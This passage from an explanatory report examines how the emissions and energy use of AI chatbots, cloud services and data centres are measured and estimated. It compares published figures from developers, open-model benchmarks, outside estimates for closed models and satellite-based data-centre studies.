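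A company that took this route could publish a correct Scope 1 and 2 report that covered its offices and little else. Readers might then mistake its very small total for the footprint of ChatGPT or Claude. OpenAI says it is coordinating with its data-centre partners, which suggests that it is collecting data on more than its offices' electricity use, but it does not say which scope it will report the rest under.

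SpaceX's Colossus site, where Anthropic rents capacity, shows how emissions could go uncounted. If emissions from the site's gas turbines count as SpaceX's Scope 1, they are Scope 3 for Anthropic and for any business whose requests to Claude run there. SpaceX had not published a total as of August 2026, so Anthropic would need to get the figure from SpaceX, or might use the regional grid average, which leaves out on-site power.

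If SpaceX had instead bought the turbines' output from another firm, the emissions would fall under Scope 2. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* finds no established convention for passing the carbon intensity of such on-site power to business customers. The Protocol also has no agreed way for a cloud provider to pass on its location-based or market-based figure in proportion to a customer's use. Only the market-based figure reflects clean-power contracts. Microsoft's location-based average is more than four times its market-based one, so the emissions attributed to a developer renting its servers would depend heavily on which figure was passed on.

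Microsoft's and Amazon's published totals probably include the electricity used by the servers they rent out, but do not list it separately. An increase in Microsoft's Scope 2 emissions could therefore come from OpenAI, other cloud customers or Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot. Adding a full footprint for OpenAI to Microsoft's published total would count many of the same servers twice.

This matters for estimates that start from the AI company. Leitmotiv's *Leading AI company OpenAI faces legal action over climate impact* (2026) announced a complaint that the think tank and ClientEarth, an environmental law organisation, made to UN human rights experts. Leitmotiv estimates that OpenAI's activities could add about 116 million tonnes of CO2e between 2026 and 2030. It compares this five-year total with the combined emissions of Norway and Ireland in a single year. The estimate averages about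 23 million tonnes a year, more than Microsoft's headline total for its latest financial year.

The estimate covers emissions "associated with" OpenAI, whoever owns the servers. This is a reasonable way to assess a company's responsibility, and probably better than looking at its Scope 2 emissions alone. But unless researchers know how much of the server owners' electricity OpenAI used, they can't add the figure to the owners' totals or check it against them.

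### What cloud customers can see

Cloud providers give each customer an estimate of its own emissions. The three largest now cover Scopes 1, 2 and 3, but Llopis-Garcia's October 2026 comparison shows that they break the numbers down differently.

| Tool | Finest breakdown | What it means for AI |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Sustainability | Three named services (EC2 computing, S3 storage and CloudFront content delivery), with the rest under "Other" | Rented servers appear under EC2, and ready-made models bought through AWS fall under "Other" |
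| Google Cloud Carbon Footprint | Individual products | Vertex AI, Google's platform for building with AI, and the Gemini API, its paid interface, have their own lines |
| Microsoft Emissions Impact Dashboard | Customer subscription | AI is mixed with everything else in the subscription |
| Microsoft Azure Carbon Optimization | Individual resources that the customer has set up | AI can be separated from other work, but not by model |

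AWS Sustainability replaced the Customer Carbon Footprint Tool. Microsoft will retire its dashboard on 31 March 2027 in favour of Carbon Optimization, which will make it easier for customers to isolate their AI use. None of the tools breaks down emissions by token, request or model.

Google's customers can get closest to a per-token figure. A business that used only one Gemini model in a month could divide the emissions on its Gemini API line by the tokens on its bill. For example, 3.9 kilograms for 100 million tokens would be 39 grams per million tokens, which happens to be Llopis-Garcia's estimate for a mid-sized model on an average grid. Most businesses use several models, so they would get only an average across them. The result would also depend on the rule Google used to allocate emissions from training and idle machines, and credit for clean-power contracts. Still, if enough customers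 published their results, outsiders could compare products in a way that they can't today.

A business that buys Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service can't do the same division, because the "Other" category on AWS may include databases and dozens of other services. A person who uses the ChatGPT or Claude app has no cloud account and gets no emissions data.

Developers are better placed than their customers to attribute energy use. Anthropic can see an AWS statement for the servers it rents and has its own records of which jobs ran on them, so it could separate training from inference and Claude's chatbot from its paid API. Amazon knows how much electricity the servers used but not necessarily what each job was for. A figure for the chatbot would require both sets of records, and the equivalent records for every other cloud provider, all using the same rules for idle machines and shared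 cooling.

Business customers may press for more detail, since revised European reporting standards call for companies to list purchased cloud and data-centre services separately where applicable. No major AI provider currently offers customers independently audited carbon figures for a particular model or service. Customers who need a number multiply their tokens by a published estimate, but the results for all customers may not add up to what the provider emitted. Llopis-Garcia therefore warns companies not to present such a figure as the provider's own allocation.

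## Energy measured on open models

Anyone with the right hardware can run an open-weight model and measure its electricity use, even if the developer discloses nothing. Researchers have done this for dozens of models, and their results explain fairly well why some responses use far more energy than others. The results are much less useful for estimating the energy use of ChatGPT or Gemini, because outsiders can't run those models or replicate how the companies serve them.

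### How outsiders take the measurements

Measuring energy use requires power readings, a start and end time, and a count of the work done. Most researchers use software to sample power from sensors inside the accelerator throughout the run. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025), from a project at the University of Michigan, does this with the Zeus software library.

Energy can also be measured with a meter outside the machine. *MLPerf Power* (2024) covers everything from tiny sensors to data-centre servers. In its tests of the smallest devices, the device signals when it starts and finishes, and an external monitor records current and voltage. A computer then adds up the power over that interval and divides by the number of inferences to get the energy per inference.

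Chip sensors are convenient, but they miss the energy used by ordinary processors and cooling, and the energy lost in the power supply. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, put accelerators at only 50–70% of a data centre's energy use. The choice of which components to count can even reverse a comparison between machines. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared a small desktop system with a workstation card on the same work. The desktop system used 0.61 times as much energy as the card when they counted only its GPU, but 1.03 times as much when they included the rest of its chip package, such as memory.

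To compare models fairly, researchers give them the same prompts on the same hardware with the same batching rule. They also have to exclude the start and end of each run, when the chip is partly empty. Yang and Armour keep more requests waiting than the server will accept, then discard the first 10% and last 15% of each run. Researchers then divide the energy by the number of tokens or responses. They often report results in joules, and 3,600 joules equal one watt-hour.

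### The main benchmarks

Luccioni and colleagues trace this work to a 2024 comparison of AI tasks by Sasha Luccioni, Yacine Jernite and Emma Strubell. It led to the AI Energy Score, which rates models from one to five stars. The table compares its design with those of two larger studies from 2026.

| | AI Energy Score | Chung and colleagues | Yang and Armour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 40 in the December 2025 results | 46 | 86 |
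| Prompts | 1,000 per task, run ten times | Seven tasks, from chat to video generation | Seven scored tests, including maths, coding and tool use |
| Hardware | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia H100 and the newer B200 | Six systems, from a gaming card to a server with eight H100s |
| Requests at once | One | Varied, to find the most efficient setting | As many as the server can handle |
| Energy counted in the main results | GPU only | GPU only | GPU only |

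Results vary widely. Luccioni and colleagues list figures from 0.06 watt-hours per 1,000 queries for a tiny text model to 3,426 for Command-R Plus, a large chat model. Chung and colleagues' figures for current models average 184 joules (0.05 watt-hours) for a single chat response and 4,625 joules (1.3 watt-hours) for a hard science question answered with reasoning. Chung and colleagues belong to the team behind the Michigan benchmark, which added reasoning tasks to its public leaderboard in February 2026, according to The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Release* (2026).

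Models that score higher don't always use more energy. Across Yang and Armour's tests, IBM's Granite 4.2 30B scored 77.6 with reasoning on and used about 27 times as much energy as a Google Gemma 4 model that scored 79.5 with reasoning off. Outsiders who know only how capable a closed chatbot is would therefore have little idea of how much energy it uses.

### Answer length and reasoning

A longer answer uses more energy because it has more tokens and each token tends to take more energy. The chip keeps a working record of every conversation in its memory. As answers grow, fewer conversations fit, so each pass through the model serves fewer of them.

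Chung and colleagues isolated this with Qwen 3 32B, an Alibaba model that can answer with or without reasoning. In ordinary chat, it generated an average of 627 tokens per response, and one chip could handle 512 requests at once. On science problems with reasoning, it generated 7,035 tokens per response, and the chip could handle only 128 requests. Energy per token doubled, and energy per response rose 23-fold, from 95 joules to 2,192.

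The same thing happens within a single long answer. In Yang and Armour's tests with very long outputs, tokens near the end took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as the first 8,000 or so. The chips drew nearly as much power while working on far fewer requests. Estimates that multiply tokens by one fixed energy factor, as customers' carbon calculations usually do, will be too low for long answers if the factor comes from short ones.

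Token counts aren't a reliable basis for comparing models' energy use either. Ranking models by how many tokens they generated put 18–24% of pairs in the wrong order for energy use. Two models that generated almost the same number of tokens differed 23-fold in energy use.

Estimates of the cost of turning on reasoning vary widely:

- **30 times** is the average in the AI Energy Score's December 2025 results, as reported by Metz and Bass (2025), in *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff*. A slimmed-down DeepSeek R1 went from 50 watt-hours per 1,000 prompts to 7,626, and a Microsoft Phi 4 model from 18 to 9,462.
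- **25 times** is Chung and colleagues' average, but it compares hard problems answered with reasoning to ordinary chat answered without it.
- **3.7 times** is Yang and Armour's average for 44 pairs, each the same model answering the same questions with reasoning on and off.

Differences in the prompts probably explain most of the gap. With reasoning off, the Phi 4 model used about 65 joules per prompt, which is enough to generate perhaps a few dozen tokens on a chip serving one request at a time. The huge ratio compares a long chain of reasoning with a very short answer. Yang and Armour's questions are harder, so even a model without reasoning has to write out some working. Yang and Armour also cut answers off at a fixed length, which lowers the ratio. Raising the limit for four reasoning models increased energy use by up to 6.1 times.

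No single multiplier is accurate for a chatbot that receives both kinds of question. The hypothetical service described earlier, which sent a tenth of its prompts to a reasoning model, averaged 0.94 watt-hours per prompt with the 30-fold ratio but would average 0.30 with the 3.7-fold ratio. To choose between the ratios, an outsider would need to know what people ask and how long the chatbot reasons about it.

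The extra energy used for reasoning doesn't always improve answers. In Yang and Armour's tests, reasoning raised scores by a median of 4.5 points but lowered them in 8 of the 44 pairs, partly because the models reached their token limits before finishing.

### Batch size, chips and model size

Batching requests saves energy per token because a chip draws a lot of power even when it has little to do. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of 3 to 5. Yang and Armour reran seven configurations one request at a time on a server with eight H100s. Token output per second fell by a factor of 11 but power draw fell by a factor of only 1.5, so energy per token was 6.6 times higher on average (range 2.9 to 18.5). Larger batches also make each user wait longer, which limits the batch size a chatbot company can use.

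Newer chips usually save energy, though less predictably. At matched response speeds, the B200 used less energy than the H100 in 63 of Chung and colleagues' 72 comparisons of language models. The median saving was 35%, but results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more. Memory can matter as much as the chip's generation. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b barely fits on one H100, so it can handle only 64 requests at once. On two H100s, it can handle 2,048, and its lowest energy per token is 68% lower.

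Yang and Armour's energy totals for the same model varied about fourfold across four different systems, but the models ranked in almost the same order on each. Open benchmarks are therefore fairly reliable for choosing between open models by energy use, even on hardware the researchers didn't test.

Larger models generally use more energy per token, but the total number of parameters can be a poor predictor of energy use because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Chung and colleagues found that a conventional Qwen model with 32 billion parameters used 3.56 times as much energy per token as a mixture-of-experts Qwen model with 30 billion, of which 3 billion are active at a time. If a developer published only a closed model's total size, outsiders' estimates of its energy use would still be very uncertain.

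In Yang and Armour's tests, storing a model's parameters in 8 bits each instead of 16 cut energy use by about a quarter with almost no change in score. But Chung and colleagues found that with small batches, the 8-bit versions used more energy than the 16-bit ones.

### Agents

Measurements of agents' energy use are newer and much scarcer. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of published energy figures, gives a reference value of 0.34 watt-hours for a short chat answer and 321 watt-hours for a session with a coding agent. The chat value draws on 33 estimates and the session value on three, which range from 41 to 1,200 watt-hours. Its value of 150 watt-hours for one delegated task comes from a single estimate, which may well be the one Hausfather made from his own work history.

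Direct tests on small open models give much lower numbers. *AgentStop* (2026) measured agents running on consumer devices. A coding task could take 50–60 calls to the model, and a failed coding task wasted about 3 watt-hours, compared with 0.35 for a failed web-research question. Three watt-hours is about a hundredth of the energy used in TokWatt's coding session, but the model in *AgentStop* was small and the task was a single bug fix.

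An agent's design also affects its energy use. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared several set-ups on software tasks and found that more complex ones generally used more energy, and that a lightweight one usually used the least.

Token logs can't easily make up for the missing energy data. An agent sends much of the same text to the model again at every step, and some of it may count as cheaper cached tokens. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) adds that an agent may hand work to sub-agents whose calls don't fully appear in the main log. A user who added up the visible tokens could therefore overestimate or underestimate the energy used.

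### Testing estimates of training emissions

Outsiders can't rerun a large model's training, so they check their methods against figures that developers have published. Wang and colleagues did this in *Hugging Carbon* for the 292 popular Hugging Face models that had a usable emissions figure. About 74% of their estimates fell within a factor of two of the published figure, and 82% within a factor of three. They estimated emissions of 8,176 tonnes for Llama 3.1 405B and 1,010 tonnes for Llama 3 70B, while Meta published 8,930 and 1,900 tonnes, respectively.

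This is a decent result for such varied data, but it overstates the method's accuracy. Wang and colleagues removed implausible disclosures, then dropped the 5% of models with the largest errors and the 5% with the smallest before calculating the results. Some of the agreement also comes from similar methods. Meta calculates its figures from chip hours, rated power and a grid factor, and Wang and colleagues use much the same arithmetic when a developer publishes those inputs, so both could make the same mistake.

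A second experiment is more relevant to developers that disclose little. Wang and colleagues took models with good data, hid some of it and estimated the emissions again. When they kept the amount of training computation but hid the details of hardware and running time, the median error was 57% of the true value. When they also hid the computation, leaving little more than the model's size, the median error was 99%.

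Even that understates the problem, because the percentage error of an estimate that is too low cannot exceed 100%. An error of 99% could mean that the estimate is nearly twice the true figure or only a hundredth of it. The paper's error measure therefore cannot establish its claim that the method is accurate to within about a factor of two in 90% of these cases.

Of the 4,387 language-model repositories that Wang and colleagues sorted by data quality, 3,053 disclosed at most the model's size. Their emissions total for all the models, 60,000 tonnes give or take 40%, is more reliable than their estimates for individual poorly documented models, because those models make up only about 7% of it.

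Developers of closed chatbots usually don't even publish a model's size. Without it, the method assigns the model the average emissions of comparable ones, but nobody can say which open models are comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra. The 74% success rate therefore doesn't apply to models whose developers disclose nothing, and a factor of two is too narrow a margin of error for their estimates. The test also covers only training, so it can't validate an estimate of the energy used to answer a prompt.

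### From open models to closed chatbots

University of Michigan's *AI energy use* acknowledges that the Michigan software can't measure queries to proprietary models in private data centres. Companies can, however, run it on their own models. The AI Energy Score offers a sealed software package that lets a company test a closed model without revealing it, but all 40 models in the December 2025 results were open. A company that used the package would still be measuring one request at a time on an H100, which isn't how it serves the public.

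An estimate for a closed chatbot therefore has to start from an open model and adjust for the differences. The table shows the likely direction of the error without this adjustment.

| Difference | Likely error in the laboratory figure |
|---|---|
| The laboratory ran one request at a time, and the company runs large batches | Too high, often by 3 to 18 times |
| The laboratory kept its server full, and the company keeps spare machines for busy periods | Too low |
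| The laboratory counted only the GPU | Too low, by about 1.7 times on Google's figures |
| The closed model's size is unknown | Too low for a flagship larger than the models tested, too high for a light one |
| The company routes easy prompts to small models | Too high for a typical prompt if the laboratory tested a large model |
| The company uses custom or newer chips | Probably too high |
| Real conversations include long histories, files and searches | Too low |

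Batching is the largest of these that outsiders can quantify. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a 2026 paper from Microsoft, found that well-known estimates and measurements based on unrealistic serving conditions overstated energy use by 4 to 20 times. Microsoft benefits from lower estimates, but the range is close to the one Yang and Armour measured independently at Oxford.

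A laboratory can fill a server with requests, as Yang and Armour did, but it can't reproduce a service with hundreds of millions of users. A large company can spread requests over thousands of machines and design its chips and software together, which probably lowers the energy per token. But the company also has to answer quickly at the busiest hour, which raises the energy per token. Yang and Armour warn against applying their results to lighter loads, and they couldn't test models with more than 400 billion parameters.

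Routing is harder to correct for, because the direction of the error depends on what is being estimated. A test of one large model will probably overstate the energy used by a typical prompt, since a small model may handle it. Testing only the small model will understate the average across the whole service if a few prompts go to a model that reasons at length.

These errors don't reliably cancel out. In Chung and colleagues' tests, the average chat response used 0.05 watt-hours at the most efficient settings on the B200. Multiplying that by 1.7, Google's factor for other equipment and idle machines, gives about 0.09, a little over a third of the 0.24 that Google published for its median prompt. Gemini's model may be larger, its prompts longer, its batches smaller or its 2025 chips less efficient, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributes.

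## Outside estimates of closed chatbots and their data centres

Outsiders can't run a closed model, but they can time its answers, look up its price and read the specifications of the chips it probably runs on. Several researchers have used these clues to estimate the energy a single response uses. Others have estimated the electricity use of whole data centres, partly from satellite images of the buildings. The estimates for short answers agree better than one might expect. The data-centre totals are of little use for estimating chatbots' energy use, because nobody outside the companies knows how much of a data centre's work comes from chatbots.

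### From 3 watt-hours to 0.3

The most widely repeated figure is de Vries's 2023 estimate of about 3 watt-hours for a ChatGPT request, or ten times as much as a Google search uses. The research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated that ChatGPT needed 3,617 servers to answer 195 million requests a day. De Vries assumed that each server drew its maximum power of 6.5 kilowatts around the clock, which comes to 564 megawatt-hours a day, or 2.9 watt-hours per request.

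The accuracy of the result depends on the server count. In early 2025, Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* traced that count to an assumption that each request had 4,000 input and 2,000 output tokens. Two thousand tokens is about 1,500 words, far longer than most chatbot answers. Responses in one large dataset of chatbot conversations averaged under 270 tokens.

Epoch AI made its own estimate for GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, by counting calculations:

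1. **Model size.** Epoch AI had earlier put GPT-4o at about 200 billion parameters, give or take a factor of two. It took the high end, 400 billion, and assumed that the model uses a quarter of them for each token.
2. **Calculations.** A token takes about two calculations per active parameter, so a 500-token answer takes 100 trillion.
3. **Chip time.** An Nvidia H100 can do 989 trillion calculations a second. Epoch AI assumed that chips serving a chatbot manage 10% of that, so the answer takes about one second of one chip's time.
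4. **Energy.** With its share of the server and the building, an H100 can draw 1,500 watts. Epoch AI assumed 70% of that, or 1,050 watts, and one second at 1,050 watts is 0.29 watt-hours.

The 10% assumption is the hardest of these to check. Epoch AI tested it against the prices that companies charge for running Llama 3.1 405B, an open model of known size. Rented H100s running at full capacity could generate a million tokens for about 22 cents, but the average price was $3.50. If the sellers made no profit, their chips were running at about 6% of the maximum, and if they made a profit, the figure would be higher. This test is only useful if OpenAI runs its chips about as efficiently as the companies that sell access to open models.

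Epoch AI described its estimate of 0.3 watt-hours as somewhat pessimistic, and said that other assumptions could give anything from about 0.1 to 4. OpenAI could meter its own servers, but its *Environmental Impact of AI*, a page for teachers and students, cites Epoch AI's estimate under a heading about ChatGPT's "actual energy usage".

The 0.3 watt-hour estimate leaves out training, but Epoch AI's other numbers allow a rough estimate of it. Epoch AI put training runs for models like GPT-4o at 20–25 megawatts for about three months, or roughly 49 gigawatt-hours. ChatGPT was then handling a billion messages a day, and GPT-4o was nine months old. Spread over nine months of messages at that rate, or 270 billion, training would add about 0.18 watt-hours to each. The true figure was probably higher, because ChatGPT had handled fewer messages a day earlier on and other models answered some of them,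 but it would have kept falling for as long as GPT-4o stayed in service.

### Estimating energy from response speed

Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, covered 30 models, including closed ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. They multiplied the time a response takes by the power of the server producing it, divided by the number of requests sharing that server, and then applied PUE. Only the time comes from observation, because public benchmarks record how quickly each model starts to answer and how fast it writes. The researchers had to infer the rest:

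- **Hardware.** They used reports of which chips each company had bought, and assumed a 10.2-kilowatt server with eight H100-class chips for most models.
- **Model size.** OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish sizes, so their flagship models went into the largest class, which occupies all eight chips.
- **Batch size.** They assumed eight requests at a time, on the grounds that batches above 16 would make users wait too long.
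- **Overhead.** They used Microsoft's average PUE of 1.12 for OpenAI's models and Amazon's 1.14 for Anthropic's.

These are some of their results, in watt-hours:

| Model | 100 tokens in, 300 out | 10,000 tokens in, 1,500 out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.84 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.7 | 30 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 7.0 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 24 | 34 |

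The estimate depends heavily on batch size, because the formula divides the server's power by it. Chung and colleagues ran between 128 and 512 requests at once on a single chip. If ChatGPT handled 64 at once and wrote each response at the same speed, the estimate for GPT-4o would fall to about a quarter, even if the server drew twice the power.

A deeper problem is that the method gives slower responses higher energy estimates. Large batches slow each response but cut the energy it uses, so a company that uses them could get a higher estimate while using less energy. Results for open models suggest this is a real weakness. Jegham and colleagues give three Meta models with 70 billion parameters each 0.25, 0.64 and 1.10 watt-hours for the same short prompt. They assume the same host and type of server for all three, so most of that fourfold spread must come from differences in measured speed.

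Jegham and colleagues also disagree with Epoch AI about DeepSeek-V3. They estimated that it uses 3.5 watt-hours for a short answer, about eight times as much as GPT-4o. Epoch AI thought it probably used less energy per token than GPT-4o, because only 37 billion of its parameters are active at a time. The two groups also disagree about GPT-4o mini, the smaller version of GPT-4o. Because it responded slowly, Jegham and colleagues concluded that OpenAI was running it on older chips, and they gave it the same estimate as GPT-4o, 0.42 watt-hours. Epoch AI inferred that it used much less energy because its price was less than a tenth of GPT-4o's. A laboratory can test DeepSeek-V3 because its files are public, but only OpenAI could say who was right about GPT-4o mini.

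### How far two unknowns stretch an estimate

A hypothetical example shows how much estimates can vary when data is missing. A server draws 10 kilowatts in a data centre with a PUE of 1.2 and writes a 500-token answer. If the server produces 5,000 tokens a second across all its users, the answer takes up a tenth of a second of its time and uses 1,000 joules, or 1,200 with overhead, which is 0.33 watt-hours. At 1,000 tokens a second, the same answer uses 1.67 watt-hours.

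| Server's total output | Electricity per answer | Emissions at 100 g/kWh | Emissions at 400 g/kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens a second | 0.33 Wh | 0.03 g | 0.13 g |
| 1,000 tokens a second | 1.67 Wh | 0.17 g | 0.67 g |

The highest figure is twenty times the lowest, but a user would see no difference between them. If text appears on the user's screen at 50 tokens a second in every case, the faster server handles 100 people at once and the slower one handles 20, but nobody can tell this from timing an answer. The answer also doesn't show which grid powered it.

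The range is at most twentyfold, and it is realistically narrower if the two unknowns are unrelated, since both are unlikely to be at their extremes together. If each range covers, say, 90% of the plausible values, spread in a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the widths combine as √((ln 5)² + (ln 4)²) ≈ 2.1, or a range of about eightfold. If the company disclosed the server's output, the uncertainty would fall to fourfold, and if it disclosed only the grid, to fivefold.

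### Why short answers are a minor household use

Even so, published figures for short text answers are close together. Epoch AI estimated 0.3 watt-hours and Jegham and colleagues estimated 0.42 for GPT-4o, while Altman gave a figure of 0.34 and Google reported a median of 0.24. These four figures differ by less than a factor of two. Both outside estimates came out before the companies published anything, so the researchers can't have adjusted their assumptions to match. *QUESTION re energy consumption of AI for report* (2026), a short note from Global Footprint Network, found that the evidence lined up "surprisingly well". It also cites a 2026 modelling study in the journal *Joule* with a median of 0.31 watt-hours and an interquartile range of 0.16 to 0.60.

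The case for not worrying about ordinary use is even stronger, because it doesn't depend on the agreement. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from Epoch AI, compares a chatbot message with the 29,000 watt-hours an average American household uses each day. At 0.6 watt-hours a message, the household would have to send over 400 messages a day to increase its electricity use by 1%. The average ChatGPT user was sending about eight queries a day in April 2025, according to a Reuters report that Jegham and colleagues cite. Eight messages would add less than 0.02% at 0.6 watt-hours each, and less than 0.1% even at de Vries's 3 watt-hours.

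Those eight messages would use 1% of the household's electricity only if each used about 36 watt-hours, over a hundred times Epoch AI's estimate. No published estimate for a short answer from a non-reasoning chatbot model is close to that. Better disclosure would therefore make no practical difference to someone who asks a chatbot a few short questions a day and wonders whether to feel bad about it.

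The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, and some of it is probably coincidence. Epoch AI's figure is for a 500-token answer and Jegham and colleagues' is for 300 tokens, so they differ by a factor of more than two per output token. Altman never defined his average, and Google's number is a median for a different chatbot. The *Joule* study is probably the Microsoft paper on unrealistic serving conditions, and Microsoft benefits from low figures.

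### Long reasoning, agents and total use

Heavier uses can exceed the 36 watt-hour threshold. Jegham and colleagues estimate that a long prompt to o3 uses 39 watt-hours, so eight of those a day would add about 1% to the household's electricity. The standard deviation for that figure is 20 watt-hours, and the batch-size problem applies to it too. Epoch AI estimated that a 10,000-token document would raise a GPT-4o query to about 2.5 watt-hours, and a 100,000-token one (roughly 200 pages) to almost 40. Processing the document uses that energy once per upload, not with each follow-up question, and Epoch AI expected that better algorithms could reduce it sharply.

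Outside estimates agree less about reasoning than about short answers. In Epoch AI's test on a small sample of its own chats, o1 and o3-mini wrote about 2.5 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. Jegham and colleagues estimate that o3 uses 17 times as much energy as GPT-4o on a short prompt. The models and prompts differ, but a reader looking for the effect of reasoning will find very different multipliers in respectable sources.

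The energy use of AI agents is even less well documented than that of chatbots. Ten agent prompts a day at Hausfather's median of about 150 watt-hours each would add 5% to the household's electricity use, which is no longer trivial. But his work was unusually demanding, and TokWatt's three estimates for a coding session differ thirtyfold. Ostrovsky says that over 90% of American AI users rely on free chatbots, whose energy use is better understood, but agents may account for most of the electricity.

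Jegham and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would use between 392 and 463 gigawatt-hours in 2025 and cause 138,000 to 163,000 tonnes of CO2e emissions. They assumed 772 billion queries, four-fifths short and the rest of medium length. The range is far too narrow, because batch size alone could change the total several-fold and the number of queries is a projection from early 2025. Still, the total is close to Hugging Face's estimate of 310 gigawatt-hours a year for all ChatGPT prompts, which uses Altman's figure for energy per prompt.

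Both totals are small. Spread over a year, 463 gigawatt-hours is an average draw of about 53 megawatts. Ostrovsky estimates that AI computing worldwide uses tens of gigawatts in mid-2026. Even if the total were only ten gigawatts, GPT-4o's text chats would account for about half a percent of it. Most of the rest must go to other companies' chatbots, longer and harder requests, agents, images and video, business software, training and experiments, but outsiders can't tell in what proportions. Even if the 0.3 watt-hour figure is accurate, it can't be used to estimate how much energy AI as a whole consumes.

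### Counting data centres from above

A study led by a Harvard team, published in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026, covers hyperscale data centres, the largest class, which the big cloud companies mostly run. *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* (Dominici, 2026) explains that no public, authoritative list of these sites exists, so the team compiled its own. It found 403 in the United States and checked each against satellite images. The team deliberately did not use the companies' sustainability reports.

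A satellite image can confirm that a building exists but not how much power it uses. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, the June preprint of the study, describe the rest of the method:

1. They collected or inferred each site's electrical capacity, cooling included. The average was 39.9 megawatts.
2. They couldn't observe how hard each site was running, so they assumed an average load of 58% of capacity in their central scenario and between 48% and 70% in the others. Across 403 sites, 58% gives about 82 terawatt-hours a year.
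3. They gave each site the mix of power plants in its grid region. A plant that generates 10% of the region's electricity counts as supplying 10% of the data centres' demand.

The published study estimates that the data centres used 82 terawatt-hours of electricity (68–99 across the scenarios) from May 2024 to April 2025, or 1.8% of US consumption, with emissions of 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide (21–31 million). Virginia has 142 of the sites and accounts for a quarter of the electricity use.

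Some readers will have seen a different number. The journalist Emily Atkin reported the study's result as 31 million tonnes, which is the top of the range. The earlier versions of the paper are further off:

| Version | Electricity (TWh) | Emissions (million tonnes CO2) | Grams per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 draft | about 93 (implied) | over 52 | about 560 |
| June 2026 preprint | 82 | 45 | 545 |
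| Published, November 2026 | 82 | 25.7 | about 313 |

The electricity estimate fell slightly between February and June, when the team introduced its load scenarios. The emissions estimate for the same 82 terawatt-hours then fell by more than two-fifths before publication, which reversed one of the main findings, that the data centres' power was dirtier than the national average. The February draft, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), estimated that it was 52% dirtier. The June preprint put the difference at 48%, with about 90% of demand in regions above the average. Dominici's account of the published paper puts only about a quarter of demand in such regions, and the new figure of 313 grams per kilowatt-hour is below the national average of 370 used in the preprint.

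The published average of 313 grams per kilowatt-hour is believable, unlike the preprint's 545 grams. Nearly all of a grid's emissions come from fossil fuels, which supplied 54% of the electricity in both the June and November versions. For the average to be 545 grams, each fossil-fuelled kilowatt-hour would have to emit about 1,010 grams, as much as a coal plant, although gas supplied more than twice as much of the power as coal did. At 313 grams, each would emit about 580, which fits a mixture of gas plants (roughly 400 grams) and coal plants (roughly 1,000).

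Atkin called the Harvard study "almost certainly a massive, massive undercount", though she did not blame the researchers, because nobody knows how many hyperscale sites there are. Guidi and colleagues estimated that their sample captured 56–82% of the electricity used by US hyperscale sites in 2024, which International Energy Agency (IEA) figures imply was about 120 terawatt-hours. Google's accounts also suggest that the study's total is low. The company reported location-based electricity emissions of 11.7 million tonnes in North America in 2025. Allowing for that year's growth, Google would account for about a third of the study's total, leaving little room for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Correcting for the IEA's figure would raise the estimate by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8, which would make the undercount sizeable but not massive.

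The bigger problem is that the study's figures are old. Edwards (2026), in *America's biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries*, quotes Guidi's warning that electricity use and emissions could already be substantially larger. Ostrovsky says that AI alone now uses a few percent of US electricity, more than the 1.8% the study found for all activity at the 403 sites. Part of that gap comes from growth and part from differences in method and coverage, but outsiders can't tell how much comes from each.

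Several outside experts told the Associated Press that modelling was reasonable because the companies aren't open about their power use (WGAU, *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution*, 2026). That seems fair, and the study does well at what it set out to do. It doesn't show anything about chatbots, because its method covers only the electricity going into each building, not what the servers do with it. Jegham and colleagues' total for GPT-4o would be about half a percent of the 82 terawatt-hours, but this ratio is only a rough indication because the two estimates rest on very different assumptions.

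### Worldwide totals and AI servers

Estimates for all the world's data centres have the same limitation. According to WABE's *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers*, the United Nations University put their 2025 electricity use at 448 terawatt-hours and their emissions at 189 million tonnes. Öko-Institut's *Climate Divide Data Centers*, a German study that applied regional grid factors to about 6,700 data centres, estimated no less than 485 terawatt-hours and 170 million tonnes. The German estimate is 8% higher for electricity but 10% lower for emissions, which implies about 350 grams emitted per kilowatt-hour, against about 420 in the UN estimate.

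That is decent agreement for such a hard problem, and it makes total electricity use one of the better-known quantities in this subject, though not well enough known to check individual companies. The UN researchers complained that many companies and places don't reveal how much their data centres consume, or even where and how big they are (Borenstein, in *Energy, water use and pollution of AI and data centers*). Öko-Institut estimates Amazon Web Services' emissions at about 14 million tonnes, whereas Amazon's own report doesn't separate them from the emissions of its vans and warehouses. Even the Öko-Institut figure combines Claude with every other customer's work.

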